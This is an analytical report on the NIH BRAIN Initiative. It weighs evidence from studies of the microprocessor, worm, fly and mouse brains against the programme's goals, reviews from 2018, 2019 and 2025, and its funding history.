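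The best result came from reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable result, and they recognised the clock only by comparing the six signals with 25 they already knew.

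Jonas and Kording's analysis of a sample of 64 transistors is relevant to Mitra's claim that correlations between pairs of neurons account for much of what recordings show. Most pairs of transistors were barely correlated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how many would switch together. Jonas and Kording did not try a model fitted to the correlations between pairs, so Mitra could still be right.

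Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip may be an unfair stand-in for a brain. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and brains are noisy, have spare capacity and evolved rather than being engineered. Methods that suit brains might fail on a machine in which 44 per cent of single faults stop everything. Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts, and an experimenter can change any of them. This is a good answer to anyone who blames poor data for the slow progress of neuroscience, but a weaker one to anyone who thinks neighbouring neurons do related jobs, so that averages over a brain region are more informative than averages over a patch of chip.

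The experiment was also unfair because Jonas and Kording ran three complicated programs and never chose the instructions. They accept that the lesion test would have worked better if the chip had been repeating one arithmetic operation. Neuroscientists can simplify an animal's task too, though never that far. The study therefore shows that complete data and standard analyses are not enough by themselves to explain even a fairly simple machine. Someone who suspected the chip contained an adder and searched the same data for one might have done much better. Jonas and Kording suggest trying new methods on a processor before trusting them on a brain. A method that failed there could still work on neurons, but its users would need to explain why.

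### The worm with a known wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* is probably the closest biological equivalent of that chip, because biologists have had the wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since 1986. If wiring were enough to predict how signals travel through a nervous system, they should have been able to predict it in this worm first.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons carried both a calcium indicator and a protein that activates them in response to light. Every 30 seconds, a laser activated one neuron for up to half a second while a microscope filmed the others. Coloured markers identified the neurons, so the researchers could combine results from 113 worms. The head has 188 neurons, so there are 188 × 187 = 35,156 ways to stimulate one and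 watch another. They measured about two-thirds of these pairs (23,433) and found a reliable response in 1,310, or 6 per cent of those measured. Their statistical test was strict and left many pairs undecided.

They couldn't compare these responses directly with a list of synapses. If neuron A excites B and B excites C, stimulating A can activate C even though no synapse joins them. They therefore built a simulation from the connectome, with synapse counts for the strength of each connection, gene activity to decide which connections excite and which inhibit, and common assumptions about timing. They stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones, using

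*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

On this measure, a perfect prediction scores 1 and predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so it did worse than predicting the average, which ignores the wiring.

Neurons joined directly by a synapse were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart, and pairs for which the wiring diagram predicted large responses tended to have larger measured ones. But the predictions still fit the measurements poorly, even after the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of every connection in the diagram to improve the fit, without adding new connections.

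One reason is that neurons also release signalling molecules, including small proteins called neuropeptides, that drift to cells they have no synapses with. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that could not release these molecules normally, and the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. A neuron called RID has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, yet stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses were weak or absent. The researchers also found 53 other candidate pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only in this way.

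However, the researchers had immobilised the worms, and the engineered strain is sluggish even when free. It crawls at 0.02 millimetres per second after receiving the drug that switches on the light-sensitive protein, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Some synapses may matter only when a worm is moving. The simulation's assumptions about timing could also be wrong, but that would not explain why many pairs with a direct synapse showed no response in the recordings. Wiring alone is clearly a poor guide to signals in an immobilised worm, and probably in a moving one too.

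In *BRAIN 2025*, NIH's working group had proposed recording every neuron in a small transparent animal to test whether its behaviour could then be explained. Randi and colleagues came close to achieving the recording, with data from 186 of the head's 188 neurons across their worms. But the worms were held still, so the atlas has almost no behaviour to explain. It predicted which neurons tend to be active together in an unstimulated worm better than the wiring did, which is useful but is a prediction of activity, not behaviour.

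The roles of individual neurons remain uncertain too. Biologists had thought that the neuron AVJ promoted forward movement after egg-laying. Randi and colleagues found that stimulating it activates AVD, a neuron associated with backward movement, and concluded that AVJ probably helps coordinate backward movement as well. After 37 years with the wiring diagram, researchers were still revising basic facts about what individual neurons do, so on this evidence the working group's test has not been passed.

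A later modelling paper, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, simulates a core group of neurons involved in forward and backward movement. The researchers stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the resulting map with the one from Randi's data. Without stimulation, the forward neurons settled at higher activity than the reversal neurons, which biased the model towards forward movement. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* uses recordings of the worm's brain to simulate what would happen if an experimenter activated the neuron AVE. Researchers can check such predictions against the atlas. In living worms, stimulating the right-hand AVE neuron did activate its partner AVA.

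### Models built from the fly's wiring

Fly researchers have had more success with wiring, partly because they added other information to it. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They combined earlier reconstructions into a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. The wiring did not provide 734 of the numbers the model needed, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. To find these, they trained the network to estimate the motion in video clips, repeatedly adjusting the numbers to reduce its error. They used no recordings of neurons in the training.

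They trained 50 such models and compared the ten that performed best on the task with 26 earlier experimental studies. Biologists had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to brightening or dimming light. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32. The models also picked out the T4 and T5 cells, which biologists already knew to be the first in the pathway to respond to a particular direction of motion.

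The models also suggest a mechanism. One kind of T4 cell responds to bright edges that move upwards. In the models, neurons that respond to the centre of the cell's small patch of the scene excite it quickly, while neurons that respond to the area just above inhibit it after a delay. A rising edge crosses the centre first, so the excitation arrives before the inhibition and the cell responds. A falling edge crosses the upper area first, so the delayed inhibition arrives in time to cancel much of the excitation. Experimenters had found the same pattern of fast excitation and delayed inhibition in real flies.

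Lappalainen and colleagues then took away parts of the information to see which parts mattered.

| What the model had | Preference for brightening or dimming | Preferred direction of motion |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed wiring and task training | Accurate | Accurate |
| Detailed wiring, with random values for the unknown numbers | Accurate | Poor |
| Task training, with the sign of each connection and which cells connect, but no synapse counts | Accurate | Poor, although it found which cells detect motion |
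| Task training, with only the connections between cell types | Poor | Poor |

The model could predict how cells respond to brightness from just the wiring and the signs of the connections. It also needed information about the circuit's function to predict which direction of motion the motion detectors respond to.

Even then, the T4 cell's preferred direction varied across the 50 models: upward in some, downward in others, and neither in the rest. The average task error was 5.297 for models with the correct direction and 5.316 for those with it reversed, a difference of less than half a per cent. Marder met the same problem in lobsters, but here one measurement resolves much of it. An experimenter who finds that the real cell prefers upward motion can discard the other models, and the remaining ones also give the right answer for two of the cells that feed into the T4 cell.

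The model relies on several assumptions besides the wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues took the sign of each connection from studies of gene activity, assumed that strength rises in proportion to the number of synapses, treated all cells of a type as identical, and repeated one local circuit across the whole eye. They left out electrical synapses and neuromodulators. Their most important assumption, based on decades of experiments, was that the circuit detects motion. They chose this circuit because they could check the model against many existing results, so most of its successes reproduce known findings. The model also suggests that a cell type called TmY3 detects motion through a separate pathway. Recording from TmY3 would be a harder test, because the answer could not have influenced how the model was built.

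Lappalainen and colleagues tested the general method on known systems. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies using only the wiring and the task to see how well they could recover the rest. When neurons connected to only 10 per cent of their possible partners, the activity of neurons in the copies had a typical correlation of 0.85 with the originals. At 80 per cent, the correlation was 0.38. When the team also used rough estimates of connection strength, it was above 0.9 at every level of connectivity. Jonas and Kording had called for this kind of check. The results suggest that the approach should work best in sparsely connected circuits, or where synapse counts are a good guide to connection strength.

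Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the FlyWire connectome to model 127,400 neurons across the fly's brain, without training it on anything. Each neuron has a voltage *v* that rests at −52 millivolts, and it spikes if *v* reaches −45. A spike adds to the input *g* of every neuron downstream in proportion to the number of synapses, with a minus sign if the first neuron inhibits. The input then fades and the voltage follows it:

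d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5 and d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52))/20

with time in milliseconds. Because the voltage reacts more slowly than the input fades, a single burst of input raises it by at most (5/20)^(20/15), or about 16 per cent, of the size of the input. The only number that Shiu and colleagues had to choose freely was the effect of one synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. A resting neuron therefore needs input from about 160 excitatory synapses at once to spike, or a steady stream of smaller inputs.

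They used this model to study which neurons make a hungry fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, spiked every time. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it spiked in only 1 of 100 attempts, so the result depended on the actual wiring.

Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, and 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But a rule that always predicted no lift would have been right about 92, or 87 per cent, so it is more informative that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that lifted the proboscis. Across all 164 predictions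 they tested, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent without this screen.

The model's most impressive predictions went against what biologists expected. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons labelled Ir94e attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that they would instead suppress feeding, though less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons do. In living flies, activating them reduced the response to weak sugar but did not abolish the response to strong sugar, as predicted. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons form similar numbers of synapses (103 and 78) with the same target. From these direct connections alone, one would expect both groups to activate it. The model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed this. In the simulation, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons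 that suppress the target.

In their model of the fly brain, Shiu and colleagues relied on software to infer which chemical each neuron releases, and treated all neurons as electrically identical. They also assumed that every neuron is silent until something excites it, which caused some of the errors. A neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, perhaps by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. In the model, that other cell is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model also failed for Usnea, a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides. They began with circuits whose sensory neurons and outputs other experimenters had already identified. For most of the brain, nobody would know which neurons to stimulate or which output to watch.

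The fly and worm results differ partly because they were scored differently. Shiu and colleagues mostly predicted yes-or-no effects in two circuits that run from the senses to movement, and said their predicted firing rates were unlikely to be accurate. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response for every pair of neurons they had measured. A fly model scored the same way might also do badly. Biology may also contribute, since Randi and colleagues think drifting neuropeptides may be especially effective in an animal as small as the worm.

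Researchers who study the fly's wiring without focusing on a particular circuit can reach different conclusions about how signals travel. Some network analyses found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead describes activity as arising from small, largely independent groups of neurons, and calls for perturbation experiments to find out how far signals spread.

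### One decision across the mouse brain

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of experimental and theoretical groups, set out to develop "a unified brain-wide theory of a complex behavior", according to *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*. Its members agreed on one task for every mouse. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the centre. A correct turn earns water, and a wrong one brings a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The pattern is sometimes faint or missing. For stretches of 20 to 100 trials, it appears on one side 80 per cent of the time, so a mouse that notices can make a good guess. When the pattern was missing, the mice chose correctly 58.7 per cent of the time.

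*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reported recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The researchers inserted Neuropixels probes 699 times in a grid that covered 279 brain areas. The headline figure of 621,733 neurons includes signals that mix several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, about one in eight, and the main analysis used 62,857 of them in 201 areas.

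The researchers looked for activity related to the pattern, the mouse's choice, the feedback and the movement of the wheel. Signals about the pattern were the least widespread. They appeared in the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and in the primary visual cortex after about 42, then reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain at 100 to 120 milliseconds. Only 0.5 per cent of neurons distinguished left from right patterns once the analysis allowed for the mouse's choice and other related factors. About 4 per cent distinguished left from right choices in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, and some of the strongest choice signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. The researchers could read the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of the 201 areas. Nearly every area responded to feedback, although much of that response may reflect the mouse licking up the water.

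Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems supports a given behaviour. The data do contradict the expectation that choice signals would appear in just a few places. But the recordings show where activity accompanies a choice, not which areas the mouse needs to make one. Meshulam and colleagues mention that some of the signals could be copies of a command that originates elsewhere. They also cite earlier experiments in which silencing an area with apparently relevant activity made little difference to behaviour. A model in which a few areas make the decision and then send it to the rest therefore seems compatible with the recordings. The researchers say they could not determine whether the different systems make specific contributions to the decision.

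Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study is a reason for caution here, because they also found meaningful signals in the activity of the whole chip without learning how it computed anything. The mouse study controlled for related variables much more carefully than they did. Its Granger analysis of influences between brain areas found links among all the major regions, most of them in both directions. On the chip, the same family of methods got some directions right and missed others, so these links are better treated as suggestions for what to test in perturbation experiments.

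The map may turn out to be more valuable as a public data set. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* uses recordings from 20 of the mice, covering 21,568 neurons in eight brain areas. For each mouse, the researchers hid one of the recorded areas and tried to infer its activity from the others. The results can be checked against the hidden recordings, but inferring an area's activity does not explain what the area does. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, which presents a probe with four times as many recording channels as the original, still describes knowledge of how processes in different regions work together as "extremely limited".

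### What a fixed question added

| Test | What the researchers fixed beforehand | How they judged the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | Three games, but no hypothesis about the computation | Comparison with the known design | Patterns without an explanation |
| Worm | A standard measurement for every pair of neurons | Predicted against measured size of response | Wiring predicted poorly |
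| Fly vision | The circuit's function | Comparison with 26 earlier studies | Mostly correct, with a mechanism |
| Fly feeding and grooming | The sensory neurons and the output | Mostly yes-or-no effects of perturbation | 84 to 91 per cent correct |
| Mouse decision | The animal's task | Where each variable appeared in the activity | A detailed description, with little theory |

The two fly studies came closest to explaining how a circuit works, and both began with a specific question about that circuit. This fits Engert's view that scientists should decide what they want to know before they collect data. But the fly researchers also worked on unusually well-studied circuits, used an easier standard of success than the worm researchers, and had a complete or nearly complete wiring map of the relevant part of the brain. Any of these could account for much of the difference in results.

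The comparisons within the fly vision study are better evidence, because Lappalainen and colleagues changed one thing at a time. With the wiring held constant, the models predicted the direction of motion well only when the researchers had trained them on the task. So in at least this case, knowing the circuit's function added information that its wiring did not provide.

Every mouse in the study performed the same decision task, but the researchers didn't choose the recordings to test two rival accounts of how a mouse decides. To do that, they might have picked two theories that disagreed about which brain area leads, silenced one of the areas in dispute, and compared the effect on the mouse's choices with what each theory predicted. The data haven't yet produced a theory but may still support one, since Meshulam and colleagues present their analysis as a first look.

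The fly results also support the planners who wanted to collect data first. Shiu and colleagues used a general-purpose connectome to answer their own questions, and several of their answers held up in perturbation experiments. Some of their co-authors had helped build FlyWire, so they were not entirely independent users. Still, their predictions would have been impossible without the map, which was not made to study the proboscis.

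A harder test would start with a circuit whose function nobody has measured. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the fly's wiring to predict that six little-understood cell types help it see shapes, and that each responds to lines at particular angles. Experimenters can check this by recording from the cells while a fly watches lines at different angles. If the prediction holds, a wiring map and a general knowledge of vision will have been enough to find a function that nobody had observed, whereas a failure would suggest that the motion model's success depended more on what biologists already knew about the circuit.

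## What the Initiative's advisers concluded in 2018, 2019 and 2025

NIH officials reviewed the BRAIN Initiative's progress in 2018, a panel of outside scientists reviewed it in 2019, and NIH staff wrote a plan for the next decade in 2025. The panel went through the 2014 goals one by one and listed what was still missing, so its report is the most useful for checking results.

### The directors' progress paper

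Mott and colleagues published the 2018 review in *PLOS Biology*. Two of its three authors, Joshua Gordon and Walter Koroshetz, directed the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) and the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke. The directors of those institutes jointly lead the Initiative, so both men were reporting on their own programme. The review covers the seven goals of *BRAIN 2025* in turn, with a "very brief note on progress" for each.

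Mott and colleagues' firmest figures are for NIH's funding, which came to more than 500 awards worth nearly $1 billion. In fiscal 2016 NIH funded as many engineers as neuroscientists, which suggests that it had attracted toolmakers from other fields. But they did not compare results with the targets that had set dates, or name any target that researchers had missed. They wrote that teams were building theoretical models to explain and predict how particular circuits behave, though they did not name a circuit that anyone had explained. They also expected the Initiative's tools to help produce newly approved drugs and devices for brain disorders over the following decade, a prediction that can be checked in 2028.

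### How the second working group gathered its evidence

NIH's director, Francis Collins, convened a second working group of outside experts in April 2018, chaired by Catherine Dulac and John Maunsell. Its tasks were to review progress, suggest changes to the 2014 goals, identify new opportunities, and consider how the Initiative could train and equip other neuroscientists. The group was not asked to assess whether NIH would have achieved more by spending the money another way.

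The group published its findings in 2019 in an NIH report, *The Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Initiative 2.0* (BRAIN 2.0). It had examined NIH's awards and their results, held three public workshops and three open meetings, and twice invited written comments. Two of the open meetings were at the annual gathering of the Initiative's researchers, and the third was at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting. Policymakers and health professionals also attended, but the group probably heard mainly from people who held BRAIN grants or might apply for one.

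Dulac and Maunsell presented the findings to Collins's advisory committee in June 2019 and again that October. According to Koroshetz, Gordon and colleagues in *Charting the Course for the Next Phase of the NIH BRAIN Initiative*, Collins accepted the report and NIH began planning how to carry it out.

| Goal | The group's verdict in 2019 | What it found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types | Progress "far exceeded expectations" | Tools to reach chosen cell types in people, monkeys and rats |
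| Wiring maps | All major goals met | Faster preparation of large samples, sharper MRI |
| Recording | Good progress | Recordings of 1 to 10 million neurons in a behaving mammal |
| Perturbation | Considerable progress, but no goal fully met | Control of single cells deep in the brain and in moving animals |
| Theory and analysis | Many goals achieved | A comprehensive theory of any brain system |
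| Human neuroscience | Dramatic successes, with continuing difficulties | Well-shared data, networks for clinical trials |
| Combining the methods | Roughly as expected, which meant a slow start | No specific targets to check |

### Cells, maps, recording and perturbation

The group called the cell-type work "a model of success". It gave much of the credit to high-throughput sequencing of single cells, which became widely useful only after the 2014 plan. NIH was ready to use it because it had paid for ten pilot projects that tried different ways of classifying cells, and it then expanded the work into the census network. This is a good argument for setting a goal and funding several methods, since nobody in 2014 could be sure which would work best.

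BRAIN 2.0 states that all the major goals had been met, but this is harder to accept for wiring maps. The 2014 plan's long-term goals included comparing the wiring of hundreds or thousands of animals to see how differences affect behaviour, which the group itself described as a task for the future. An earlier milestone, mapping the wiring of an animal after recording its activity, was also unfinished. The group described the MICrONS project on mouse cortex as still under way, and for zebrafish it cited a map of only the nerve fibres that have an insulating sheath.

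The group also wrote that segmentation had become 100 to 1,000 times faster, which would meet the 2014 target exactly. It attributed the gain to machine learning and to microscopes that image along 60 or more paths at once. That figure probably covers only machine time and leaves out the human work that made large maps so expensive. It therefore makes maps of whole mammalian brains seem closer than they were.

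The group was too pessimistic about recording. It thought recording a million neurons in a behaving mammal remained "out of reach", but Demas and colleagues did it in a mouse two years later.

On perturbation, the group reported that by 2019 experimenters could control about 100 neurons independently while imaging neural activity and observing the animal's behaviour. Ngai's later account of the decade omits this figure. The 2014 plan had not expected that level of control until year 6, so the group brought the later targets forward, to 1,000 neurons in year 6 and 10,000 in year 7. Most such experiments required the animal's head to be held still, which limits the behaviour researchers can study. The group also wanted to know the fewest chosen neurons an experimenter must activate to change a mammal's behaviour, because the answer would show whether the larger numbers are worth pursuing for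 every kind of behaviour.

### Why theory lagged behind

The group's plainest criticism was that "we do not yet have a comprehensive theory of any specific brain system". It added that most of the important theoretical questions in *BRAIN 2025* had no definitive answer, but that researchers had achieved many of the goals in this area. Both statements can be true because the 2014 plan put software for analysing data and theories of how the brain works under one heading.

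The software had worked well. A program called Kilosort could separate the spikes recorded by a 384-channel probe almost as fast as they arrived, and other programs could find neurons in a film or track an animal's movements on video. Researchers need these programs to use large recordings, but the programs only turn raw measurements into cleaner ones.

Researchers had also begun to train artificial neural networks on tasks like those they give to animals, then study how the networks solved them. Networks that learn the same task can have very different connection strengths, but the group wrote that their activity usually settles into a similar, fairly simple pattern. If brains do the same, researchers might understand the computation without knowing every connection strength. That would ease Eve Marder's worry about circuits that differ but behave alike, but not remove it, because the fly-vision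 models that Lappalainen and colleagues later trained on a single task still gave different preferred directions for one cell type.

One of the group's best examples of progress began with a theory. Modellers trying to explain vision in mammals had proposed that a ring of connected neurons could hold a single patch of activity, which would move around the ring like a compass needle. Biologists later found such a ring in the neurons that track which way a fly is facing. They needed new tools to see those neurons at work, but the theory helped them recognise the pattern.

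The critics have a stronger case on the question of how many neurons an experimenter must record to explain a given behaviour. The 2014 planners thought that recordings from a few test cases in worms and young zebrafish, where nearly every neuron can be recorded, would settle it. By 2019 researchers could make those recordings, as planned, but the group found the question still "largely unanswered" and blamed the lack of a theoretical framework.

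NIH had also funded less theory than tool-building, so this does not prove that theory is harder. Theorists might have made more progress in those five years with more money. The group described support for theory outside brain imaging as "piecemeal" and often available only alongside an experiment. *BRAIN 2025* had proposed that laboratories take in mathematicians and computer scientists for three to six months to try out a collaboration, but NIH had not done this. One of its fellowship schemes for bringing in researchers from quantitative fields supported only about a dozen postdoctoral scientists a year.

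The group recommended more grants for purely theoretical work and warned against relying on a single approach. It thought a model with every biological detail would probably explain little, but very simple models ignored differences between cells that experimenters had found to matter. For the long term, it proposed attempting a complete theory of one small animal, such as a hydra, worm, fly or young zebrafish, that would connect single cells to behaviour. Such a theory could show which measurements an explanation needs, so toolmakers could concentrate on those.

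### Whether to turn from tools to discovery

Under the 2014 plan, NIH was soon due to shift most of its effort from building tools to using them. The group supported this only in part. It wrote that neuroscientists were "poised to apply" the new technologies, but its first major suggestion was to stay on the existing path and keep paying for technology alongside studies of circuits. It did not say how to divide the budget. Of its twelve short-term goals for recording, ten concern tools and methods, one concerns ethics, and only one is to learn something about the brain. The goals for perturbation include more discovery, such as finding the circuits that cause addiction and aggression.

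One reason to keep spending on tools was that many had not reached the people who needed them. Universities reward scientists for inventing an instrument, but seldom for writing its manual or repairing other people's copies. Laboratories that did help newcomers gave up their own time to do it. Money was also a problem, since making 1,000 Neuropixels probes cost more than $2 million. The group suggested that NIH might set a target for the share of inventions that reach users, perhaps 15 per cent, which the group described as typical in high-risk industries. Without a target, NIH could count a tool as a success once a paper about it had appeared.

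Few laboratories were sharing their data effectively. A file of spike times is much less useful to other researchers if the animal's age, sex and strain are recorded only in the original laboratory's notebook. Poor sharing weakens the argument for collecting data first and finding the questions later, because that approach depends on other people being able to use the data. In January 2019 NIH announced that it would require the Initiative's researchers to deposit their data in public archives. The group went further and wanted everyone to use standard formats and a central NIH server, with consequences for those who did not.

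The group also asked for more emphasis on behaviour and wrote that most laboratory tasks were too restricted to reveal much about a circuit. Krakauer and colleagues had made a similar complaint two years earlier, but they distrusted the automated measurement that the group recommended.

### The case for large projects

The group's second major suggestion was to put "ample" resources into what it called transformative projects, modelled on the cell census. Hundreds of small grants could each describe some cells in some region, but the results would be hard to combine unless the laboratories agreed on methods beforehand. Other problems seemed to need similar coordination because they involve everything from molecules to behaviour. The group accepted that such projects are risky, and for balance it suggested that NIH also protect research by individual laboratories.

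It offered five examples:

- tools to reach and control medically important cell types in many species;
- a map of the entire mouse brain, from synapses to behaviour;
- an atlas of cell types in the human brain;
- an explanation of one circuit that fails in a psychiatric disorder, with a way to protect or correct it;
- an account of how the brain retrieves and uses memories and its internal models of the world.

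NIH later set up large programmes that match the first three examples: the Armamentarium for cell access, BRAIN CONNECTS for wiring, and the BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network for human and other primate cells. These programmes produce tools, maps and catalogues. The other two examples require explanations, which are harder to divide among dozens of laboratories and harder to recognise as complete. NIH funded research on circuits through smaller grants, including 41 awards in fiscal 2018. But the suggestion to work on a larger scale had its clearest effect on tools, maps and catalogues, where the Initiative was already strong.

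### How far to trust the reviewers

The group of experts pointed out two things that a count of papers would not show. The Initiative had not funded Neuropixels, and the technology for brain stimulators that respond to a patient's brain activity was largely in place before the Initiative began. Neither fact flatters NIH, so including them makes the rest of the report more believable.

Its judgements about progress were less reliable. It overrated progress on wiring maps and underrated progress towards recording a million neurons. BRAIN 2.0 gives 2021 as the planned date for a comprehensive atlas of mouse cell types, but Yao and colleagues published it in December 2023. That was well ahead of the target set in 2014 but behind NIH's schedule for the census.

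A larger problem is that the group had no comparison to show what would have happened without the Initiative. If the time needed to trace a neuron fell a hundredfold during a programme, reviewers could correctly report a huge improvement, but much of it might come from machine-learning methods that other people developed for photographs. The group wrote of "explosive growth" in machine learning.

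None of these reviews is fully independent. NIH staff wrote the 2018 paper, and NIH convened the 2019 group, whose members were experts in the field they were judging. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Bader, Bingham and colleagues, 2025) analysed part of the programme's first ten years, with some attention to other ways of funding research, but NIH programme officers and analysts wrote it. Their conclusions may still be right, and reviewers from outside neuroscience might have missed technical distinctions, such as the one between tracing a neuron and proofreading it.

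NIH could reduce both problems by asking specialists to rate instruments without knowing who paid for them. It could pair each BRAIN-funded microscope or probe with one that another funder supported at about the same time and for a similar cost, and ask which had been more useful. Some specialists would recognise the instruments, but they would at least be comparing the programme's instruments with alternatives.

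### The 2025 roadmap

The second working group asked NIH to be prepared to review the results again after five years. NIH's next major planning document was instead a roadmap for future research, which NIH (2025) dated August and released in November. According to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*, Ngai surveyed about 100 researchers who work for the Initiative in some capacity, then showed their combined answers to outside researchers. Outside neuroscientists had chaired the groups behind the two earlier plans. J. Anthony Movshon of New York University called the new document thoughtful, but said it "came from a very different process".

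The first of the roadmap's four priorities is to connect the Initiative's databases, which hold nearly 12 petabytes in nine separate archives. Single data sets can exceed 300 terabytes. A researcher who wants to know whether neurons that use a certain gene also have unusual connections may have to search two archives that describe cells differently. The 2019 group wanted one central server. NIH now proposes to keep the specialised archives but give them common standards, so that researchers can search them together. It also plans to restrict access to some human data, because someone who combined a donor's genetic sequence with brain images might be able to identify the donor.

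A second priority is therapies that act on particular circuits, and a third is research on the human brain, including tests of less invasive devices. Both move the Initiative closer to medicine, although NIH still describes its approach as "technology-driven and disease-agnostic". NIH intends the Initiative to develop methods at an early stage, then leave work on specific diseases to other NIH institutes and to companies. Joshua Sanes of Harvard described the circuit therapies as the clinical follow-up to about 20 years of mapping circuits. He expected human studies to be the most exciting part of basic neuroscience over the next decade.

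The fourth priority, NeuroAI, would use artificial intelligence to study neural circuits and use what researchers learn about circuits to improve artificial intelligence. Movshon questioned how much the Initiative could add when industry already invests so heavily. Of the four priorities, NeuroAI is also the closest to the theoretical work that the 2019 group found lacking. Better models of circuits could help fill that gap, but a network that accurately predicts a recording may be nearly as hard to understand as the neurons it models.

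Movshon also found the roadmap vague about how NIH would reach its goals, saying, "It doesn't give you something to argue with." The 2014 plan was specific enough that anyone could check whether researchers had recorded 10,000 neurons by 2020. NIH calls the new plans evolving, so it may add targets of this kind later. If it doesn't, reviewers in 2035 will find it much harder to say whether the programme succeeded.

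Sanes and Marder were more worried about whether NIH could carry out any ten-year plan. The Initiative's budget had fallen to less than half its 2023 peak, NIMH had lacked a permanent director since June 2024, and the Trump administration had removed Koroshetz from his post. Sanes guessed that the United States would not achieve the goals within ten years if politics continued in the same direction. Marder said that many scientists were struggling to keep their laboratories open, and that planning a decade ahead "may be a waste of time and effort" when nobody knew the next year's funding. Ngai told The Transmitter that the work would continue at any level of funding, but that how much the programme could attempt would depend on that level.

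### Merging the tool programmes

In 2026 NIMH's *BRAIN Initiative*, an outline for a future NIH funding programme, proposed combining two lines of grants for instruments. One funds ways to identify, reach and map cells, and sensors that show their activity. The other funds technologies that record or alter that activity. This division has become awkward because some projects fall under both lines, such as designing a voltage sensor and a microscope fast enough to read it. Under the proposal, a team doing this work would apply to one programme, which would support a tool from an untested idea to a version that many laboratories could use.

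This could help with the distribution problem the 2019 group described, provided NIH reserves enough money for the later stages. Making an existing probe cheaper or easier to use may look dull beside a new idea when both compete for the same grant. The outline calls the existing efforts "highly successful" but gives no figures for how many laboratories have adopted the resulting tools. NIH could ask applicants at the later stages for those numbers and renew support only for tools that other people use.

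## What grant and citation records show

NIH's working group recommended spending $4.5 billion on the Initiative over ten years from fiscal 2016, according to CenterWatch, an average of $450 million a year. Congress came fairly close to that total, but the funding was uneven. NIH had awarded nearly $1 billion by 2018, and its budgets for 2020 to 2025 add another $3.1 billion. These figures omit 2019. The annual budget was $500 million in 2020, peaked at $680 million in 2023, and then fell by more than half in two years.

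### Two streams of money

Congress sets the Initiative's base funding each year, but it fixed the 21st Century Cures Act amounts for 2017 to 2026 in advance. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives the split between the two for 2022 to 2025. The 2021 figures are derived from the increases Ngai announced in *Congress passes budget bill*, and the 2026 figures from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

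| Fiscal year | Base funding ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Difference from the recommended average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 460 | 100 | 560 | +110 |
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 | +170 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 | +230 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 | −48 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 | −129 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 | Ten-year plan over |
| 2027 | Undecided | 0 | Undecided | Ten-year plan over |

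The 2024 fall in funding came from the 2023 budget. Cures Act money rose by $298 million that year, and Congress took the opportunity to cut base funding by $238 million. When the Cures Act money dropped back on schedule, the base stayed at its reduced level. If Congress had kept the base at $468 million, the Initiative would have had $640 million in 2024 and $559 million in 2025.

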